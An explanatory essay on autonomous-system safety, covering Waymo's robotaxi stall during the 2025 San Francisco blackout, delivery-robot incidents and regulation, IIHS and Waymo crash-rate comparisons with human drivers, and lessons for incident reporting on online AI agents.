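On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to Hoodline (2025). Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Waymo's explanation that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which delayed the answers. Cars stood at junctions and on main roads, and at least one city official said they had impeded emergency vehicles, as Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell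 (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a question, or 40 questions a minute in total. They can easily handle 1,000 cars that each send one question an hour, which is about 17 a minute. But if 400 of the cars reach traffic lights that have lost power in the same minute, the last one waits ten minutes, and so do any cars stuck behind it. An operator that plans for the average number of questions will have too few staff in such emergencies, when it is most important to keep the streets clear.

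Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. A limit on the number of cars waiting for help could have triggered this automatically.

Another difficulty, according to Stanford CIS, is that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff who help one car at a time may not see which car has to move first.

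During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then returned them to depots in waves. It later updated the whole fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The cars should then need to contact staff less often. The update helps less when a car cannot reach staff at all, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. There seems to be no public evidence of how the updated cars have handled another power cut of that size.

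### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots carry food and groceries along pavements, mostly by themselves, and staff step in when one gets stuck. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that more than 20 US states class them as pedestrians. Pennsylvania has done so since 2020. Its law requires the robots to give way to people on foot and limits them to 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas and 550 pounds without cargo.

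Cities regulate delivery robots mostly by limiting where they can go. San Francisco confines them to less busy areas, Chicago has banned them from two small parts of the city, and Toronto has barred them from all its pavements since 2021, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. Banning robots from an area is crude, but passers-by can see whether a robot is breaking the ban.

A speed limit matters because stopping distance grows faster than speed. Or gives the standard formula, with speed *v*, reaction time *τ*, braking rate *a* and a safety margin:

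stopping distance = *v* × *τ* + *v*² / (2*a*) + margin

Or's example values for a warehouse robot are a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres. With these values, a robot needs about 1.1 metres to stop from a walking pace of 3 miles an hour, and about 10.5 metres from Pennsylvania's limit of 12 miles an hour. Pavement robots may brake harder, but a robot that can see only a few metres past a parked van should travel much slower than the legal limit.

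Even slow robots can endanger people by standing still. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh. A robot made by Starship Technologies had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. The lights changed while she was still in the road, and she had to force her chair over the kerb beside the ramp. Ackerman writes in *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot* (2019) that Starship changed the robots' programming and that they were back on campus four days later under closer human supervision.

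No public record seems to show whether Starship's robots blocked a ramp there again, but similar problems have occurred elsewhere. In September 2025, a Serve Robotics robot in West Hollywood cut across a man on a mobility scooter, braked in front of him and collided with him. Serve told CBS News that a system meant to predict people's movements and give way had instead put the robot in his path, and described the full stop that followed as the robot's "fail safe state". A stationary robot cannot run anyone over, but on a narrow pavement or a kerb ramp it may leave a wheelchair user with nowhere to go. Developers could require robots to clear a ramp or crossing before stopping, and treat only certain places as safe to stop.

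It is hard to say how common such encounters are. In *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, Tu reports that a city official in Santa Monica, where one company runs 50 to 100 robots, said complaints are rare. But people complain only if they know whom to contact, and councillors in Glendale, California, did not at first know which company's robots had appeared on their streets.

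The law can also favour the robot over the people around it. Police in Philadelphia cited Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for disorderly conduct after she refused to let a delivery robot pass. Unlike Ackerman, she was deliberately protesting, but she told CNN she had thought she "had more rights than the robot did", according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*.

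### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

The best independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by US car insurers. The comparison was difficult mainly because driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

Researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded cases in which a person was driving, the car was not on a public road or there was no real crash, which left 736. They read the company's description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 159 met or possibly met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

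Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, as Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes with police records for the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The differences it published imply that its cars had 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58.

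| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% fewer | 60–76% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |

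The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the crash counts by assuming that crashes happen independently. They account for random variation but not for bias in the comparisons.

Waymo's injury figure may be biased because the company assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The IIHS study used a different method and also found 81% fewer injury crashes, so Waymo's result is unlikely to come mainly from its own choices of method. But both studies rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports written by companies, and the IIHS study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

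Critics have more serious doubts about what the human figures represent. Jacobs points out that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a car could beat the average but still drive worse than a careful person, and might therefore fall short of the British standard. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo may have had fewer severe crashes partly because it drove on slower streets.

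Results also vary by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few miles. Evidence from one city is therefore a weak guide to another, particularly a snowy one, since none of these three cities gets much snow.

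Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance.

Insurance claims offer a partial check, because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, produced by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving newer cars. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that a US insurers' association still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair costs of claims.

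Whether a self-driving car did better than a human would have in a crash depends on how the two are compared. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This is good evidence that the car braked fast, but the model puts the human driver in the same situation, and a careful person might have driven past a school more slowly at that time of day. NHTSA is examining the car's speed and its behaviour near schools.

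There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers on similar streets. That evidence doesn't cover other companies' cars or delivery robots.

### What carries over to agents online

These percentages don't measure how safe a language-model agent is when it sends emails or fills in forms. Driving is a narrow task that people have done for a century, and police keep records of how often it goes wrong. An online agent may do tasks as different as booking a room and writing about a stranger, and nobody keeps comparable records of how often human assistants send a false tip or email the wrong person.

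Exposure is also easier to measure on the road than online. One mile on a city street is roughly comparable with another, while one agent run may last a second or a day, and developers rarely publish the number of runs. Waymo also controls the software, the cars and the staff who help them, so it can correct a fault across its fleet within weeks. Control over an online agent is usually split among several parties.

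The reporting rules for cars are still useful to study, partly because of their gaps. The US requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that researchers therefore can't compare companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This method can include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

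*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving driverless cars with miles driven. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell slightly. Neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is also hard to interpret because the incidents came from several places but the mileage covered only California.

A reporting rule for online agents would therefore have to require developers to report the number of runs for each type of task, along with any incidents. It would also have to define how serious an event must be to count as an incident, since fewer than a quarter of the driverless crashes that IIHS examined were serious enough to compare with police records. Because a developer may not notice or report every violation, the people affected would also need their own way to report, as the Austin school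 district had with its bus cameras.
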